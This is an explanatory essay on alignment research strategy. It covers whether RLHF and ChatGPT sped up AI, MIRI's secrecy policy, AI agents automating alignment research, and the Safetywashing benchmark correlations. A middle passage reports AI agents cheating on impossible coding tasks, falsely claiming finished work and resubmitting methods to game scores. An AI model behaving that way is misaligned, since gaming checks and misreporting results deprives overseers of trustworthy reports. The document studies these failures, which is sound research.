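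Christiano had assumed a narrower definition of investment than the critic, and he was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent under the critic's definition. By then they disagreed much more about the effects of the money than about the amount.

| | Christiano | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment due to ChatGPT | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
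| Contribution of RLHF to ChatGPT's effect | Little | At least half |

The critic's second figure is higher partly because ChatGPT attracted money that developers would spend directly on building AGI. The critic guessed that such spending was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. If RLHF caused half of the effect, it brought powerful AI four to eight weeks closer, roughly ten times Christiano's estimate. The two estimates differ in scope, because Christiano's covers only his own work up to 2020.

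Christiano expected concern about AI's risks to delay AI by one to two years in a typical scenario that ends badly, so even eight weeks is short by comparison. But the critic worried most about added competition. With Microsoft and Google both investing heavily, the critic expected more competitors, which would be less careful than the leading laboratories and would make regulation harder. Another commenter suggested that large companies might welcome regulation that their smaller rivals could not afford.

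#### Whether the benefits need the same head start

Another objection was that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner or better, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

This answer is sound, but the benefits depend on the same head start as the harm. If RLHF would have appeared a year later without Christiano, he can take credit for only a year of extra safety research and is responsible for only a year of extra commercial use. The head start favours safety if researchers use it while the method is still worth little to companies. Christiano believed this had happened, because he had worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially.

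He thought the most compelling argument against his work's impact was that most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work well even with models as large as GPT-3, and seemed to start working only with later ones. He had expected debate and related methods to become interesting with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. Safety researchers might therefore have lost little by working on something better suited to small models while waiting for somebody else to develop RLHF. That would reduce the benefit of his early work without reducing whatever harm it did.

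### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

MIRI, by contrast, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that it would keep most of its results inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

MIRI was trying to replace confused ideas about intelligence and alignment with clear ones, and could not predict what else the clear ideas might lead to. It said an alignment theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. This limits rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so an alignment theory like it would be safe to publish. The theory might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. In that case, it could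 eventually help people build much stronger AI.

The risk depends on how soon AGI arrives. If deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, MIRI's theories would have had no time to influence capability research. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and its leaders did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

Worry about dangerous insights had also slowed the research. Some researchers had noticed that they held back from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them think through an idea before deciding whether it was safe to publish. MIRI also hoped to save the time researchers spent explaining unfinished ideas to people who had little use for them.

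MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial costs:

- It would be harder to attract new researchers and judge their work.
- Researchers elsewhere would learn less from MIRI and give it less feedback.
- Donors would have less evidence on which to decide whether to support it.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relations with other people.

MIRI kept recruiting at first. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reports three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser and gives six to eight hires by the end of 2019 as the most likely outcome. But outsiders could not check the research or correct its mistakes.

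Keeping research secret prevents acceleration only if the danger is that its ideas will spread. MIRI had no product to sell, and its new foundations for AI were not meant to match machine learning in speed or efficiency. OpenAI, by contrast, could have kept the details of RLHF private and still started a race by releasing ChatGPT.

A competitive method also could not stay secret forever, because it has to reach the developers who would otherwise use something more dangerous. MIRI accepted that its findings would eventually have to reach people who build AI. Waiting to share them would let MIRI choose what to release and to whom, but others would have less time to build on the work and would be more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

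MIRI later moved towards policy and outreach. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* welcomed the change, reasoning that if people can't speed up alignment, they have to slow down capabilities. Anyone who accepts this will tolerate very little acceleration of capabilities from alignment research, published or not.

### AI systems that do alignment research

By 2026, AI systems were doing some alignment research. If they can do it quickly enough, developers may not have to wait long for competitive alignment methods. But an AI system that can improve another system's honesty may also be able to improve that system's mathematical ability.

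In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five copies of an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one type of failure, such as deception. Each read a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours.

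For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. The agents beat the best human method on all seven types of failure for which people proposed ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150. The comparison favored the agents, because they could pick the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

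Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to what a leading company needs, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best contained only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 percent in a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the scores do not measure alignment as a whole.

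Very little in this process is specific to alignment. The agents read papers, propose training methods, run them and keep what raises the score. If somebody replaced the deception tests with mathematics tests, the same loop would be capability research. Chen and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show how well it would work, but their published code and benchmarks would make it easy to try. Their capability check does not separate the two kinds of research either, because it rejects methods that make a model significantly worse at general tasks but accepts methods that make it better.

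#### Why the same agents may help capabilities more

An agent can improve its work quickly when it gets fast, reliable feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that capability research usually provides this. Developers train a model, test it and adjust the training. In alignment, they can't safely deploy a powerful system to see whether it turns against people, so they have to judge from indirect evidence. People are often bad at such judgements, and an agent trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that those reviewers miss.

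AI agents already sometimes cheat on hard tasks or misreport their results. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of their agents' attempts. Most of those agents had just resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, which a monitor can detect. A flawed argument that a new system is safe may be much harder to catch.

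Mistakes can also build up across many studies. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance is about one in five. Papers written by copies of the same agent are especially likely to share assumptions.

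If agents speed up capability research more than alignment research, dangerous AI can arrive before a sufficient alignment method, even if the method would otherwise have come first. For example, suppose dangerous AI is six years away and a sufficient alignment method is four years away. If agents make capability research five times faster and alignment research twice as fast, dangerous AI arrives in a little over 14 months and the alignment method takes two years. These numbers are invented, but Chen and colleagues worried that alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days can't be studied in 30-minute experiments.

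A company could reserve its best research agents for alignment, but a competitor with similar agents could choose not to. The company would also be giving up faster progress on its own products, so the original argument from competition applies here too.

Improving the skills that alignment research needs most may be more practical. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can combine related pieces of evidence correctly, and whether they can help non-experts reach the conclusions that experts would. Agents with better judgement would also help capability researchers, for instance in choosing which ideas to pursue. But these researchers can correct many bad judgements by running another test, so they would probably gain less than alignment researchers would.

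## How to tell safety progress from general progress

If most alignment research also helps capability research a little, funders need a way to decide which projects are worth that side effect. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered about $120,000 for independent work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general." He called this differential progress. Nick Bostrom had earlier written about differential technological development. According to Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, people typically invoke that idea to argue for speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it.

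Christiano's criterion compares how much a project advances safety with how much it advances AI in general, and it allows projects that do both. For example, his list of topics included how few human reward labels a system can learn from. A good answer would help wherever reliable human judgement is scarce, but it would also make training cheaper for everybody. He gave no method for measuring either effect and chose projects by his own judgement.

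### An account in months

One way to apply the criterion is to ask how a project changes the time between a sufficient alignment method and dangerous AI. For example, an interpretability project that brought alignment forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by one would gain five months. A project on training methods that brought alignment forward by two months and dangerous AI forward by three would lose one month.

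Both verdicts can change once we ask what would have happened without the project.

| Project | Alignment sooner by | Powerful AI sooner by | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| Interpretability, if others were about to reach the same insight without the side effect | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Training | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Training, if others were about to find the same speed-up | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
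| Training, if early gains leave less to gain later | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row applies Christiano's worry about sudden jumps. An improvement that developers make now can't add to a later jump, so dangerous AI arrives one month sooner instead of three.

Some months before dangerous AI arrives may also be worth more than others. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* thought a key variable was the time between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. Keeping the systems people build close to what is technically possible might lengthen that period. Suppose a project removes three months from the early years but adds one month to this later period. Dangerous AI arrives two months sooner, but the project still helps if one late month is worth more than three early ones. Christiano expected most useful safety work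 to happen late, so he had reason to give late months more weight. But he had also told Open Philanthropy, in *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), that faster AI progress may leave society less prepared, a risk he thought other considerations offset.

The note argues that most research defended as differential progress does more harm than good. Its example assumes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away and a project brings it two years closer, those four lines will finish a year too late. Saving effort on the other 900 person-years doesn't help, because alignment arrives sooner only if the slowest work gets faster. The 25-year figure is invented, though, and if the slowest work took ten years, losing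 two of the 26 would do little harm.

Another comment on *a note about differential technological development* warned that without agreed numbers, people can reach any conclusion, and will want to conclude that their own work is good.

### The rule of minimal side effects

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed a rule that depends less on such estimates. Safety researchers should at least improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. To be more cautious, they should avoid advancing general capabilities at all, since a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents but also do more damage. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts, makes "minimal capabilities externalities" one of its three pillars, because a large research community can't safely do work that advances capabilities.

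Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested first measuring how much a method improves a safety metric, such as how well a system detects unusual inputs. Researchers then measure the method's effect on a standard test of general ability, such as the score in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A method that improves the safety metric without changing the general ability score passes even the cautious version.

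Their example was anomaly detection. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection without substantially improving accuracy. They also recommended splitting up mixed goals. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advised safety researchers to work on the other two.

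Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build stronger systems.

### Correlating safety with capability

The two-step check is only as reliable as its safety metric. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress, which is what the title means.

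For language models, the method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Rescale each benchmark to an average of zero and a variance of one, so that none counts for more because of its units.
3. Find the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differ most, a technique called principal component analysis. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score. It captured about 71 percent of the variation.
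4. Rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

For example, if five models ranked from most to least capable come second, first, third, fifth and fourth in safety, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.8. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

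| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Older adversarial tests of text understanding | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Avoiding social bias (three main tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
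| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Ethical conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 to −0.81 |

In every row, a higher benchmark score means a safer model. The figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Scores on about half of the benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. Models that knew more about morality did not behave better in the games, and more capable models were more sycophantic.

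Calibration is an example of how a safety metric can end up measuring capability. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time, while another is always 80 percent confident and is right 95 percent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to the accuracy times the error rate, a term that shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. The first model gets 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the second gets 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07. The second model scores better despite its worse calibration because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on the gap.

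### What later studies found

Later work supports the finding that some kinds of safety don't improve just because models become more capable. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily AI agents choose dangerous actions, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their user ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and among the most vulnerable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

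Three studies give less reason to treat safety as one quantity. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from Ren and colleagues and compared safety benchmarks that don't simply track capability. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of these benchmarks had little correlation with one another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and needed three factors to describe the results, with a single factor explaining 47 percent of the variation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and reports that capability tests with the same label usually rank models alike, while safety tests with the same label often don't. The researchers didn't attribute this disagreement to poorly built tests, because a concept such as bias may have many dimensions.

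Measuring alignment progress in months is difficult because it requires combining changes in different traits into a single figure. If a method makes a model better at refusing harmful requests but less honest, somebody has to decide how much each change matters.

Correlations from a few models can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared four safety benchmarks for agents. Two of the benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other when tested on seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. On one benchmark, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 models. A test like that could have a low correlation with capability and still be a poor guide to safety. Ren and colleagues had themselves warned that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality.

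### Reading a high correlation

A high correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is useless for safety either. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the Safetywashing researchers, a reader pointed out that newer models tend to be both more capable and better trained for safety. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if capability contributed nothing to safety. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't prove causation and may not persist in later models, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that larger models won't solve.

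A benchmark that correlates with general capabilities can still isolate the effect of a method if researchers test the same model before and after applying it. For example, the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. Ren and colleagues accepted this but didn't trust people to use such benchmarks only in this way. They cited Google DeepMind's use of one version of a bias test as a safety metric, although the test's creators had included that version only as a comparison.

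A high correlation can be a sign of success. The post's ideal is training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that each stronger model is also safer. Such a technique would come close to meeting Christiano's standard of a method that keeps working as AI improves. The correlation is therefore more useful for choosing which problems to work on than for judging a proposed solution.

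### Competitive methods under a strict rule

A competitive alignment method shouldn't make a system less capable, and it may make the system more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika also urged researchers to limit how much safety features reduce capability, and their questionnaire for safety papers asks whether an approach strongly trades off against capability or economic value. But it also asks whether the work advances general goals, such as helpfulness and "executing clear instructions". Aligning a system in Christiano's sense will often make it more helpful, so the answer will often be yes. That answer doesn't disqualify a project, but a strict rule against improving general capabilities as a side effect would.

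Whether a method looks like safety progress or general progress depends partly on the baseline. Suppose the best unaligned system scores 100 on a general test and the best aligned one scores 60. A method that raises the aligned system to 95 removes most of the alignment tax without raising the highest score, but compared with the old aligned system it looks like a 35-point gain in capability. The method could still speed up AI development by creating a product that customers want, as critics say training on human feedback did.

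The conflict is harder to avoid in research on supervising AI whose work people can't judge. Ren and colleagues found that the benchmarks in this area mostly measured capability, and concluded that many of the methods were repackaged capability research. Yet supervising an AI that plans cities better than any human planner, to use Christiano's example, requires a better judge than people. A method that supplied one would make systems both easier to align and more capable.

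In an online exchange about the rule, one critic argued that avoiding all such work would sacrifice realistic approaches to safety for small delays. The critic guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects entirely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent, or about a month over ten years. A defender agreed that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but thought researchers under commercial pressure would judge it badly and needed a simpler rule.

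In the earlier example, the simpler rule would favour a project that brings alignment forward by one month with no side effect over the interpretability project, which has a net gain of five months. The interpretability project would still match the one-month project if its benefit were half as large as expected and its side effect twice as large. If its side effect were ten times as large and its benefit as expected, it would lose four months overall. Estimates of how much human feedback sped up AI differed by about a factor of ten, so the defender's worry about bad judgement is reasonable. But the simpler rule gives up four extra months whenever the original estimate is right.
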